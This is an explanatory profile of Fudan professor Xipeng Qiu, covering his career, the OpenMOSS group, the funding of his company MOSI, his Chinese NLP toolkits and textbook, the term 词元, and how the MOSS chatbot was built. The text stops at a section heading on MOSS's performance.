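# Xipeng Qiu: career, open-source work and the OpenMOSS group

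## Who is Xipeng Qiu, and what positions does he hold?

Xipeng Qiu (邱锡鹏) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, leads a research group called OpenMOSS, and founded the company MOSI (模思智能), where he is chief scientist. Before 2023, people in the field in China knew him mostly for his software toolkits for processing Chinese text and his textbook on deep learning. He became more widely known in February 2023, when his team put online MOSS, a conversational model like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

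A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters) that has learned to predict the next token in a text. A token is the smallest unit of text that the model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word. By predicting one token after another, the model can write, answer questions and converse. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as answering questions politely. The parameters hold everything the model has learned. A developer who publishes them releases the model with open weights, so that others can download, run and alter it.

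### From student to professor at Fudan

Qiu entered Fudan as a student in 1997. His homepage lists a bachelor's degree and a doctorate, both from Fudan. He joined the teaching staff in 2007 and later became a full professor.

Qiu began outside computer science. In *独家｜复旦邱锡鹏终于出山，又融10个亿* (2026), an interview by Cao Weiyu that NetEase (网易) republished from the investment news site ChinaVenture, he recalls moving into AI on his own initiative as a graduate student and working on computer vision, which deals with images. After his doctorate, when he had a post at Fudan, he found natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language, more interesting and switched to it.

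He told this story in reply to a question about whether he was too conservative for business, so he had a reason to stress the jumps. From the second switch onwards, though, his professional record supports his account. His homepage lists him on the programme committees of the two main conferences on language processing, EMNLP from 2012 and ACL from 2014. By 2019 and 2020 he was an area chair at the two conferences, overseeing the reviewing for part of the programme. His teaching was broader than his research. He taught undergraduates about compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, and postgraduates a course called "Neural Networks and Deep Learning", which later became the title of his textbook.

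王 (2026), in *资本投向屏幕之外*, a National Business Daily report, says Qiu began working on pre-training in 2016. That would be early, since BERT, the Google model that made pre-training standard practice in language processing, came out in 2018. But the 2016 date probably comes from MOSI, because several outlets printed it in nearly the same words on the day the company announced its latest funding. It is safer to read 2016 as the year Qiu says he became interested in pre-training than as the date of a particular result.

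According to the ChinaVenture piece, Qiu discourages research done for the sake of publishing papers in his notes for applicants, and he requires graduate students to take part in engineering work. Before there was a consensus on large language models, he told his students to drop their existing research and move to the new models, even if they were doing very well in it. He then went from company to company looking for computing power. The article also credits him with first translating "token" as 词元, a term the Chinese press now uses.

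### Fudan, OpenMOSS and the Shanghai Innovation Institute

Qiu's homepage places him in Fudan's School of Computer Science, while the ChinaVenture interview of October 2026 places him in the 计算与智能创新学院, literally the "Innovation College of Computing and Intelligence". The affiliations differ because the university reorganised, not because Qiu moved. Fudan University's *Fudan announces four new innovation colleges* (2024) includes one for computing and intelligence. By April 2025 there were six, and the university's newspaper reported that all had their new leadership in place (复旦大学, 2025). Zheng, a colleague of Qiu's in language processing, describes the new college on a faculty page as the former School of Computer Science and Technology.

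Fudan University's *Exploring Fudan's English-taught AI degree* (2026) gives the official English name of Qiu's present department as the College of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence, which is not a literal translation of the Chinese name. Several of the October 2026 reports also call him a distinguished professor (特聘教授), a title Chinese universities give to selected full professors.

Within the college, Qiu belongs to the Fudan NLP Lab but does not run it. Xuanjing Huang, who took her doctorate at Fudan in 1998, identifies herself on her homepage as the lab's head. Outsiders easily confuse their roles because Qiu is the lab's best-known member abroad and one of his toolkits is called FudanNLP. Fudan University's staff list for the lab has three full professors, Huang, Qiu and Qi Zhang, followed by associate professors. Qiu and Huang collaborate closely, and their homepages list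 two of the same paper prizes, from ACL in 2017 and from the Chinese conference CCL in 2019.

Qiu leads OpenMOSS. On its lab page, the group uses the name OpenMoss Lab, traces its origin to the Fudan NLP group and describes itself as a lab "led by Prof. Xipeng Qiu at Fudan University", whose scope has since widened from language to speech, images and robots. On a newer page, it describes itself as a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institute that works closely with Fudan and MOSI. The newer description fits the group's current contact details, which are at the institute.

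Qiu is a vice dean of the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII, 上海创智学院), an AI research and teaching institution. According to 智东西's *10亿！上海大模型创企拿下新融资* (2026), he is also a full-time mentor there ("mentor" is SII's word for the people who supervise its students). It is unclear how he divides his time between the full-time role at SII and his chair at Fudan. Joint arrangements like this are fairly common in Chinese universities, and the reports that give him both titles don't explain the arrangement.

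Qiu holds a chair at Fudan, helps run 上海创智学院, the institute that hosts his group, and founded MOSI, the company that grew out of the group. The institute's research news for November 2025 includes a robotics study credited to Qiu's team and lists MOSI among the start-ups that joined the institute in releasing a family of models called Nex. These overlapping roles are not improper in themselves, but they matter more than his titles to a reader trying to work out who is responsible for a model, because "Fudan", "OpenMOSS" and "MOSI" on a release often refer to much the same people.

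### The company he did not found in 2023

Investors wanted Qiu to start a company well before he did. He told ChinaVenture that after MOSS appeared, nearly all the leading investment firms came to see him, some hoping to fund a "Chinese OpenAI". He spoke with them briefly and did not follow up.

One reason he gave was that he thought the business side of language models was immature in 2023. He also doubted that the technology would end up with models that only produce text, and he wanted a setting without much pressure in which to work on pre-training and a common way of handling text, speech and images. Raising money immediately would have put the team on a commercial timetable before it had answered those research questions. He added that a Chinese OpenAI would need patient investors and would have to do more than copy the original.

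Cao pressed Qiu on whether he had missed his chance. Cao noted that Tang Jie of Zhipu and Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest (面壁), professors of the same generation and comparable standing, had started early, and that their companies had gone public or were about to. Qiu replied that AI is a very long-term field, with opportunities in every generation of the technology and perhaps every year.

This is a founder's account of his own timing, published on the day he announced a large funding round, so it warrants some skepticism. But his group's work in the intervening years supports it. The group released SpeechGPT, which takes in and produces speech directly, in 2023, and AnyGPT, which handles text, speech and images in one system, in 2024. Both fit the research direction he says he stayed at the university to pursue. It is impossible to know whether he would have done better by starting in 2023. He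 concedes that some of the obstacles he saw then remain. He thinks a model that only answers questions is very hard to turn into a business, and that only a model that does actual work will succeed as one.

By late 2024, Qiu judged that enough had changed. General-purpose models had become much better at understanding and reasoning, and open releases let a new company build on part of that progress without repeating the work. Models had also become cheaper to run, and smart glasses, earphones, car cockpits and robots offered new places to use them. By then, Qiu and a few of his students, including Li Shimin (李世民), had agreed to aim for an AI that continuously follows its surroundings and responds in real time.

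### MOSI: founding, ownership and money

The fullest account of the company is 吕's *押注全模态实时交互，模思智能完成超10亿元Pre-A轮融资*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. It dates MOSI's founding to November 2024 and describes the company as a product of SII and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan. MOSI is headquartered in Shanghai and says about half of its staff hold doctorates. Its Chinese name plays on MOSS, the quantum computer in the film *The Wandering Earth*.

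Li Shimin, co-founder and chief executive, runs the company day to day, while Qiu supplies the scientific direction. Li entered Fudan's combined master's and doctoral programme in 2022 under Qiu's supervision and was a core author of SpeechGPT. This division of work between a professor and a recent student is common in Chinese AI start-ups, and it suits Qiu because he has two other jobs.

Qiu reportedly held about 29% of MOSI in November 2025. The company's register already listed its first outside investors by then, months before anyone announced their investment. The figure is probably out of date, because new shares issued in a later round dilute existing holders unless they also buy in. MOSI has not disclosed what share of the company its newest investors received.

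That early registration also helps reconcile conflicting dates for the first outside funding, an angel round of several hundred million yuan. 智东西 dates the round to March 2026, while most other outlets say April. Wallstreetcn reporter Lü Zhetong gives the most exact account, reporting that one of the investors, the Shanghai Future Industry Fund, disclosed the round on its social media account on 1 April 2026. April is therefore correct for the public disclosure, but the deal was made earlier. The outlets also disagree about who led the round. 智东西 names only IDG Capital, while Lü says IDG and the Shanghai fund led it together. ChinaVenture lists Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, among the backers, where 智东西 mentions only an unnamed "leading industrial investor".

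On 12 October 2026 MOSI announced a second funding round, which it calls Pre-A, of more than 1 billion yuan (roughly 140 million US dollars), led by Huakong Fund (华控基金). According to ChinaVenture, the company opened the round in May and closed it in August, after receiving several dozen term sheets (investors' written offers). Its criteria for choosing among them included speed and industry connections.

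Much of the money invested is public. 吕 points to several funds with Shanghai state backing, including the Shanghai Science and Technology Innovation Fund and Xuhui Capital. The latter shares its name with the district where MOSI has its head office, according to 金融界's *模思智能完成超10亿元Pre-A轮融资，华控基金领投，资金将投向全模态实时交互智能研发* (2026). 智东西 reports that 星连资本, an existing shareholder that invested again, is a fund linked to Zhipu, the company of the professor with whom Cao compared Qiu.

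A billion yuan is a large sum for a company less than two years old, and it reflects investors' expectations more than MOSI's commercial achievements. The announcement did not include a valuation. As 吕 notes, it also did not include customers' names or any figures for revenue, orders or paying users. In July 2026, the company opened public testing of a platform that lets developers call its models. It also has a tool for people who make audio content, and it is looking for business in cars, smart devices, education and customer service.

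Qiu rejects the label "neolab", which commentators have been tempted to apply to MOSI because it stays so close to two research institutions. The term describes start-ups by well-known researchers that raise large sums for frontier research first and look for products later. "Research itself is not a business model," he told ChinaVenture. In his plan, Fudan and SII supply trained people and basic research, MOSI turns the research into products and services, and data from real users then improves the models. He presents this loop as his own route to a Chinese OpenAI. The plan is reasonable and a fair standard to hold him to, but there is no public sign yet of paying users, the part that matters most.

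### Honours

Qiu's main honours fall into two groups: support for promising researchers, and prizes for finished work.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Young talent programme | China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) | Promise early in a research career |
| 2018 | Qian Weichang award, young innovator prize | Chinese Information Processing Society of China | Work by younger researchers on the computer processing of Chinese |
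| 2022 | Qian Weichang award, first prize | Chinese Information Processing Society of China | A body of work in the same field, with Qiu as first contributor |
| 2024 | CCF-ACM Award for Artificial Intelligence | China Computer Federation and Association for Computing Machinery | An individual's contributions to AI |
| 2025 | Wu Wenjun award, first prize in natural science | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) | Basic research in AI, with Qiu as first contributor |
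| No year found | CAAI Fellow | CAAI | Standing in the field |
| No year found | National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars | National Natural Science Foundation of China | A competitive grant for established researchers, with an age limit in the forties |

The 2024 award is the best documented of these. CCF (2024) reported that Qiu received it at the federation's annual congress and confirms that the Chinese and American societies gave it jointly. 智东西 accurately calls him the only winner in the world that year, but this sounds grander than it is because the prize goes to one person a year.

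The Wu Wenjun award also needs care, because it has several categories. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU academician wins AI sector's highest national honor* (2025), CAAI set up the award in 2011 and named it after a pioneer of AI in China, and it counts as the country's highest honour in the field. That headline refers to the achievement award, which the mathematician Xu Zongben won for 2024. A first prize in natural science is a serious distinction for a piece of research, but it is separate from the achievement award, and press notices about winners tend to blur the two.

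Two press reports from October 2026, by 智东西 and 金融界, mention Qiu's Distinguished Young Scholars grant, but neither gives the year he received it. In Chinese academia the grant is almost a title, and reporters put its short form, 杰青, next to a professor's name. Qiu lists the CAST programme on his own homepage. The evidence for the two Qian Weichang prizes, the Wu Wenjun prize and the CAAI fellowship is weaker, because it comes from biographical notes rather than announcements by the societies.

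智东西 also reports that he has repeatedly appeared on lists of the world's top 2% of scientists. Those lists rank well over 100,000 people by citations, so being listed adds little to the prizes as evidence of his standing.

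## What did Qiu build for researchers and students before 2023?

Before MOSS, most of Qiu's work helped other people process Chinese text or learn how to do so. He worked on two software toolkits, a series of papers about splitting sentences into words, and a textbook. The toolkits and early papers start from the problem that written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word begins and ends before it can do much else with a sentence.

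### Finding the words in a sentence

A favourite classroom example is 南京市长江大桥, the name of a bridge over the Yangtze. Most readers divide it as 南京市 / 长江 / 大桥, "Nanjing City, Yangtze River, bridge". But 市长 means "mayor" and 江 is a surname, so the same characters also divide into 南京 / 市长 / 江大桥, "Nanjing's mayor, Jiang Daqiao". Each of the six gaps between the characters may or may not be a word boundary, which makes 64 possible divisions. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but a program can't rule them out in advance.

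A dictionary only partly solves the problem of splitting Chinese text into words. The simplest method works from left to right and always takes the longest word in the dictionary. It splits 南京市长江大桥, "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge", correctly because it chooses 南京市 over the shorter 南京. But in 研究生命起源, "to study the origin of life", it takes the first three characters as 研究生, "graduate student", which splits 生命, "life", in half.

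Qiu and his colleagues treated the problem as labelling. Each character gets a B if it begins a word, an M if it is in the middle, an E if it ends one, and an S if it is a whole word. The bridge reading is then labelled B M E B E B E, and the mayor reading B E B E B M E. The program learns from a large set of sentences that people have already divided into words, then predicts the most likely sequence of labels for a new sentence.

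All the later steps depend on this one. Part-of-speech tagging marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. Named entity recognition picks out people, places and organisations. Parsing identifies each verb's subject and object. If the first step mistakenly reads part of the text as "mayor", named entity recognition will pick out a person who does not exist.

### FudanNLP, the toolkit for analysing text

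*FudanNLP* (Qiu, Zhang and Huang, 2013), a demonstration paper at the ACL conference, described a free Java toolkit that performed all these steps. Existing toolkits, such as Stanford's CoreNLP, were mainly for English. The paper's worked example is the sentence 约翰来自华盛顿，他生于1980年 ("John is from Washington, and he was born in 1980").

| Step | Result for the example | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
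| Word segmentation | 约翰 / 来自 / 华盛顿 / ， / 他 / 生于 / 1980年 / 。 | 97.5% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 来自 ("is from") is a verb, 他 ("he") a pronoun | 93.4% |
| Named entity recognition | 约翰 is a person, 华盛顿 a place | 98.4% |
| Dependency parsing | 约翰 is the subject of 来自, 华盛顿 its object | 85.3% |
| Time expressions | 1980年 means the year 1980 | 95.2% |
| Pronoun resolution | 他 refers to 约翰 | 70.3% |

Most of the toolkit rests on one formula. For a sentence x and a candidate analysis y, the program lists features Φ(x, y), which are small observations such as whether a word ends after 市. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results, and picks the analysis with the highest total:

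ŷ = argmax over y of ⟨w, Φ(x, y)⟩

The weights w come from the passive-aggressive algorithm, which processes the training sentences one at a time. It leaves the weights unchanged when the correct analysis already outscores the others by a clear margin, and otherwise changes them just enough to correct the mistake. The program avoids scoring every possible labelling by using the Viterbi algorithm, which builds the best sequence character by character, discarding lower-scoring candidates. Users could add their own dictionaries, and the program would rule out labellings that conflicted with them.

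The team preferred handwritten rules for some tasks. The part that reads dates, for example, uses 376 text patterns and nearly a hundred logical checks. Given a passage that mentions the 2008 Beijing Olympics and then "27 July, four years later", it returns 27 July 2012.

Qiu and colleagues were unhappy with the standard collections of annotated Chinese. They argued that one took its categories from English grammar and that another often made a punctuation mark or a question particle the head of a phrase. So they wrote their own guidelines, annotated their own collection (a corpus) of 65,745 sentences, and trained and tested the toolkit on different parts of it. This was reasonable, but it means the toolkit's 97.5% accuracy can't be compared with another system's score on another corpus. Oddly, the name finder scores higher than the part-of-speech tags it relies on, probably because the measure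 also counts the many words that are not names.

FudanNLP is no longer maintained. Its Google Code page lists version 1.6.1 in August 2013, when the project was moving to GitHub under the shorter name FNLP. A notice dated 16 December 2018 on its GitHub page announces the end of updates and names FastNLP as the successor.

### FastNLP, the toolkit for training models

FudanNLP was for people who wanted text analysed, while FastNLP, written in Python, is for people who want to train their own neural networks.

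Because neural networks learn their own features, researchers no longer had to design them by hand and instead spent their time on the code around the model, which reads in datasets, feeds examples to the network in batches, measures progress, saves the best version and spreads the work over several graphics processors. FastNLP handles most of these tasks. In the example in its documentation, which ecosyste.ms' *fastNLP* reproduces, the user runs one command to load Chinese texts labelled by sentiment, converts them to tokens, picks a version of BERT and passes everything to a component called the Trainer. The user specifies five passes through the data and accuracy as the measure. The Trainer runs the training loop, adjusts the size of the learning steps and reloads the best version at the end. Users can also insert their own code at fixed points, for instance to print the error every ten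 batches.

The Fudan FastNLP Team also supplied ready-made models for segmentation, classification and summarisation, so students could start from a working system. fastNLP's GitHub page describes it as a project of Fudan's NLP team, which is fairer than calling it Qiu's software, though the press credits him with leading the project.

Version 1.0, in October 2022, was redesigned so that the same code could run on several deep-learning frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle, but it broke programs written for earlier versions. The last release listed in piwheels' *FastNLP* came two weeks later, on 31 October 2022, and ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 5 June 2023. The project looks dormant, although the team has not announced an end to it and its one-line description still includes the phrase "in incubation". The timing fits the team's turn to MOSS, but nobody involved has given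 that as the reason.

### When the corpora disagree about what a word is

Experts also disagree about how Chinese text should be segmented, which better software does not resolve. *Adversarial Multi-Criteria Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation* (2017), which Qiu co-wrote with Chen, Shi and colleagues, illustrates this with 姚明进入总决赛, "Yao Ming reaches the final". The Penn Chinese Treebank, a widely used corpus, counts the basketball player's full name as one word and 总决赛 ("the final") as another. Peking University's corpus splits the surname from the given name and also splits 总决赛 in two. Training a program on both corpora as if they followed the same rules gives it contradictory examples, but training it on only one wastes the other's annotations, which are expensive to produce.

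The team treated each corpus as a separate task and trained one network on all of them. The network has one layer shared by every corpus and a private layer for each. Ideally, the shared layer learns what all the annotators agree on (both corpora put a boundary before 姚 and after 明), and each private layer learns the annotation rules specific to its corpus. The team tried the layers side by side, stacked, and stacked with a shortcut, but the choice made almost no difference.

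Nothing in that design stops house rules from leaking into the shared layer, so the team added an adversary. This is a small classifier that looks at the shared layer's output for a sentence, averaged over its characters, and guesses which corpus the sentence came from. Training pulls in two directions. The classifier learns to guess well, while the shared layer learns to leave it as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the guess,

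H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to corpus i. With eight corpora, H is largest when each gets one eighth. Entropy makes sense as the target here because a classifier that was confidently wrong would still be picking up some trace of the corpus.

Chen and colleagues tested this on eight corpora from two international competitions, five in simplified and three in traditional characters. They reported F-scores, which combine the share of the program's words that are correct with the share of the true words it finds.

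| Model | Average F-score | True words found among those absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each corpus | 94.14 | 68.40% |
| Shared and private layers, side by side | 94.89 | 74.61% |
| The same, with the adversary | 94.98 | 74.96% |

Nearly all the improvement came from sharing. It helped most with unfamiliar words, which are the hard part of segmentation, and the benefit carried over to posts from Weibo, the microblogging site, which look little like the news text in most corpora. The adversary, which gave the paper its title, added 0.09 points on average and raised the training time from about 10 hours to 16. The team wrote that this gain was not significant. The adversary restored the score on Microsoft's corpus, the only one that sharing had harmed, but slightly lowered the score on the largest, from Academia Sinica in Taiwan.

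Within the year, a simpler method scored higher than the earlier multi-criteria work. *Effective Neural Solution for Multi-Criteria Word Segmentation* (2017) dropped the adversary and added an artificial token at each end of the sentence to mark which corpus's rules applied. The lasting contribution of the adversarial paper is therefore the idea of learning from all the corpora at once, more than its adversarial method. Qiu's group kept that idea in its later tool fastHan, which, according to Fudan NLP, is a single BERT-based model trained on 13 corpora that handles segmentation, tagging, parsing and named-entity recognition together.

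### Two papers on pre-trained models

BERT changed what the field needed. It could be fine-tuned for a new task with only a modest number of examples, and Google's Chinese version took single characters as input, so for many purposes text no longer had to be split into words first. Qiu's publication list includes two widely read papers from this period, both now mainly of historical interest.

"How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?" (2019), by Chi Sun, Qiu, Yige Xu and Xuanjing Huang, won the best paper award at CCL. This practical guide mainly recommended continuing BERT's pre-training on text from the task or its subject area before fine-tuning on the labelled examples, with an optional stage of training on several related tasks in between. It also advised smaller learning steps for the lower layers, so that fine-tuning would not erase what the model had learned in pre-training.

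The other paper, "Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing: A Survey" (2020), classified existing models by whether they give a word one fixed representation or one that changes with the sentence, and by their architecture, training task and special purpose, such as handling several languages or running on less hardware. It appeared just as the number of such models was getting hard to follow, and the journal later gave it an award for high-impact papers. Its categories come from a time when researchers still expected to adapt a separate copy of a model to each task, an assumption that ChatGPT made look dated less than three years later.

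### The dandelion book

Qiu began teaching the course "Neural Networks and Deep Learning" at Fudan in 2015, when there was no suitable textbook for it. He wrote lecture notes, turned them into a textbook and put it online for free. The print edition came out in 2020. Chinese students call it the "dandelion book" (蒲公英书), after its cover. In 2022, Qiu published a companion volume of practical exercises, written with Baidu's PaddlePaddle team, to help readers implement the main book's material in code.

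The book has fifteen chapters in three parts. The first part covers the basics of machine learning and linear models. The second covers the main kinds of neural network, how to train them, and the attention mechanism, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. The third is harder and covers probabilistic models, generative models, reinforcement learning and the generation of sequences such as text. The book suits senior undergraduates and new postgraduates who know some calculus, linear algebra and probability, and its appendices review these subjects.

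The end of the book is the most dated. The book went to print before GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that showed how much language models gain from size. It therefore doesn't cover training a model to follow instructions or learning from human preferences, the methods behind ChatGPT and MOSS, or the diffusion models that now generate images. It gives a whole chapter to deep belief networks, which few people use any more, but only part of one to the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A student could still learn the foundations from it but would need something newer for language models.

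It is hard to establish how many universities use the book. ChinaVenture's interview article puts the number in China at over 100. That is plausible for a free book in Chinese on a subject that nearly every computer science department now teaches, but the figure is a round number from a flattering profile that gives no source or list of courses.

### 词元, the Chinese word for "token"

ChinaVenture credits Qiu with the term 词元, a Chinese translation of "token". It joins 词 ("word") and 元 ("basic unit"), since 词 alone would not fit tokens that are only pieces of words. 刘宗智 (2026), in *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译*, lists other candidates, including 代币, the blockchain term for a digital coin, and 令牌, the term for a pass that grants access to a computer system. Both are good translations of "token" in their own fields but misleading for language models.

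Only press reports credit Qiu with the word. The most specific, *Token还是词元？* (数码聚焦, 2026), a post by a self-publishing account on Sina, says he proposed it in 2021. Neither that post nor ChinaVenture identifies the paper, talk or post in which he did so, so the first documented use is unknown. He may well have been first, or he may have been the best-known of several people who arrived at the same obvious compound.

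词元 became the official word in March 2026, though accounts differ on who made it so. 北京青年报's *读懂年度词汇“Token”蕴含的创新情怀* (2026) names the National Data Administration. 数码聚焦 names the national committee that approves scientific terms, and adds that the committee recommended 词元 for trial use without forbidding the English word. These accounts probably describe different parts of the same event. The committee approves terms, while Liu Liehong, the head of the Data Administration, publicized the word by using it at the China Development Forum that month. In November the committee put 词元 on its own list of the year's research terms, as Guangming Daily's *“词元”等入选年度学科研究前沿热点词* (2026) reported.

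Officials cared about the translation because companies now sell AI by the token, so customers need a name for it that they can read. According to 网易's *Token中文名定了* (2026), Liu said China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, and called the token a "settlement unit" between the technology's suppliers and buyers.

Some critics object that 词 ties the term to text, when models now also split images and sound into tokens, and at least one commentator would prefer 符元, "symbol unit". The objection also applies to Qiu's own recent work, since AnyGPT turns speech and images into tokens. The term has still spread, and in December 2026 the language magazine 咬文嚼字 put 词元 first among its ten popular expressions of the year. Xinhua's *“小词元”丈量发展大空间* (2026) noted that only a year earlier the term had been jargon among AI developers.

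## What was MOSS, and how was it made?

MOSS was a ChatGPT-like model with 16 billion parameters. Qiu's team put it online in February 2023 and published the model itself in April. It is now of historical interest because open Chinese models have improved so much since then. Zeng, Xu and colleagues reported in *ChatGLM* (2024) that Zhipu's open models alone rose from 25.2% in March 2023 to 74.7% in June 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Current open Chinese models are much stronger still.

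### The release

Qiu's group had been publishing models that generate Chinese text since 2021. ChatGPT became its new target, but the group had little guidance because OpenAI had not explained how it built the system. Sun Tianxiang (孙天祥), a doctoral student supervised by Qiu and Huang, was the main developer. According to *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), an article and interview in Fudan University's newspaper, eight students made up the MOSS team, and more than 30 in the laboratory worked on large language models. The eventual paper has 24 authors.

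Sun described the successive versions in 新智元's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS!全新插件系统* (2023). The team called the January prototype OpenChat 001. The team lacked OpenAI's computing power, so it concentrated on data. It took user requests printed in the appendix of an OpenAI paper, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to expand them into about 400,000 conversations, and fine-tuned an existing model on the result. On 19 January, Sun typed a question in Chinese and got a correct answer in English. Lin (2023) reported in *Chinese chatbot to be made open source* that less than 0.1% of the training data was Chinese, and that Qiu was amazed because nobody had taught the model to translate.

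The next version, MOSS 002, went online for public testing on 20 February. Qian (2023) reports in *Fudan University Releases China’s First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing* that testers needed an invitation code and that many got only a message that the server was overloaded. The team apologised for the bad first impression. The news trended on Weibo, which Qiu had not expected. He thought people were excited because they had so often heard that China would need a long time to catch up.

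MOSS takes its name from *The Wandering Earth II*, a film that was in cinemas while the team was working on the model. Qiu said that researchers like to name models after screen characters and that his team wanted a Chinese one. Xu and Wang noted in *ChatGPT-like chatbot by Fudan team triggers frenzy* that some people considered the name clickbait.

Qiu first planned to publish the model by the end of March, then announced mid-April. On 21 April the team released the code, part of the data and the weights of MOSS 003, a third version. The licences let anyone study the model, but companies had to apply for permission to use it commercially.

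### Pre-training, and how much of it Fudan did

The MOSS team started from CodeGen, an open model from the American company Salesforce that had been trained on English text and computer code. *MOSS*, a 2024 journal paper by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, explains that the team did not start with Chinese because its earlier, purely Chinese models had been hard to turn into general assistants, and because the team suspected that English text covers more of the world's knowledge. The team added Chinese tokens to CodeGen's vocabulary and continued pre-training on about 100 billion tokens of Chinese and 20 billion of English. Including CodeGen's original training data, the final mixture was about 57% English, 28% code and 15% Chinese.

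Sun and colleagues say the resulting model could state facts in Chinese that its training data contained only in English. They give no measurements for this, though Sun's January test also suggests it.

The paper and OpenMOSS's model card (the description published with the weights) both give 16 billion parameters, so it is easy to check the card's figure for computing. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

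6 × (16 × 10⁹ parameters) × (700 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations

The card's total of 6.67 × 10²² includes the work Salesforce had already done. For the 120 billion tokens that Fudan added, the same formula gives about 1.2 × 10²², roughly a sixth of the total.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory provided the computing power. Sun and colleagues say that pre-training took two months on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. At 30% of the chips' top speed, a fairly normal rate, training on the added tokens should have taken about eleven days. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but failed runs and experiments may account for much of it.

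### Teaching it to be helpful, honest and harmless

To turn the pre-trained model into a chatbot, the team needed example conversations to fine-tune it on. OpenAI had paid people to write such examples, but Fudan could not afford to, so it used OpenAI's models to write them.

For MOSS 002, the team wrote 188 requests by hand, then showed text-davinci-003 a few at a time and asked for more like them. The new requests tended to drift away from the originals, so for the first 50 rounds the team used only the handwritten requests as examples. It then gave text-davinci-003 a profile of an assistant called MOSS, "born" in Shanghai on 7 February 2023. The profile described MOSS as polite, detailed and inclined to use lists. The team had text-davinci-003 write both sides of conversations up to ten exchanges long, producing about 1.16 million conversations split almost evenly between English and Chinese.

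The team's three aims were that MOSS should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that Anthropic had popularised. Each had its own training examples:

- **Helpful** meant carrying out language tasks such as writing, explaining and programming. Most of the examples were of this kind.
- **Honest** mainly meant that the model knew basic facts about itself, such as its name and developer. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning. A model could pass while inventing facts about everything else.
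- **Harmless** meant refusing dangerous or unethical requests and explaining why. OpenAI's model was reluctant to write such requests, so the team borrowed 38,873 from Anthropic, which had collected them from people trying to provoke bad answers. All of them were in English.

The team then collected about 100,000 user requests from the February test and chose around 10,000 as new starting points. It had gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, turn these into about 1.1 million conversations for MOSS 003. About 75,000 of the conversations dealt with harmlessness and 5,000 with honesty.

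Sun and colleagues report that role-playing made up 23% of the training conversations but only 5% of users' requests. This suggests that the training data did not match real use, although they say it did.

Some people in China suspected that MOSS was just a copy of ChatGPT. Sun replied that gpt-3.5-turbo was not yet available when the team finished training MOSS 002. That is a fair answer for the February version, although its training conversations came from a closely related OpenAI model. It doesn't apply to the April version, which was trained on gpt-3.5-turbo's replies.

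### Training on preferences

ChatGPT's developers had people compare answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly. Fudan had GPT-4 compare the answers instead, and used a simpler method than reinforcement learning.

The team took 113,000 conversations and collected six alternative final replies for each, one from MOSS and five from OpenAI models of varying quality. GPT-4 chose the better reply in each of the 15 possible pairs. From these choices, the team trained a preference model that gives a reply y to a conversation x a score r(x, y), by minimising the average of

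−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the reply GPT-4 preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. The preference model agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of new pairs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test, because the six models differed so much in quality.

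The preference model then scored 100,000 of MOSS's training conversations. The team sorted them into six groups, labelled each reply with a quality mark from 0 to 100, and fine-tuned MOSS on the labelled text. This taught MOSS what a reply marked 100 looks like, and when people used MOSS, the software always prompted it for a reply with that mark. In the team's tests, this method worked about as well as reinforcement learning and needed less computing.

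The models released on 21 April had not been through this stage. The model card still lists the preference-trained versions as due "in the near future", so people who downloaded MOSS that spring did not get the best version the team described.

### Tools

MOSS 003 could use a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator. Asked for the perimeter of a pentagon with sides of 120, 80, 150, 180 and 240 cm, it first wrote an internal note that the problem required adding the sides, then a command for the calculator. The surrounding software stopped the model, ran the command and inserted the result, 770. MOSS then wrote the answer.

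The team again generated the training examples with OpenAI's models. It also included ordinary conversations in which a tool was switched on but not needed, so that MOSS would learn when to leave it alone. Sun and colleagues tested how well this worked:

| Tool | MOSS called it when it was needed and switched on | MOSS called it although it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 99.3% | 3.9% |
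| Calculator | 89.2% | 28.7% |
| Equation solver | 52.3% | 7.7% |

Calls to a switched-off tool did little harm because the software could ignore them. Missing nearly half the equations was more serious, and the team blamed the many ways people phrase such problems. One tester quoted by 新智元 gave MOSS a school puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage. Sometimes MOSS used the solver and got the answer right, sometimes it set up the wrong equations, and sometimes it didn't use the solver at all.

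In the October 2026 interview republished by 网易, Qiu described MOSS's tool use as well ahead of its time and said the first model the team released already had it. The April weights did, but the February test version did not. Sun and colleagues credit an earlier project, Toolformer, as their inspiration, so the idea was not new, but few open chatbots could use tools in April 2023.

### How good was it?

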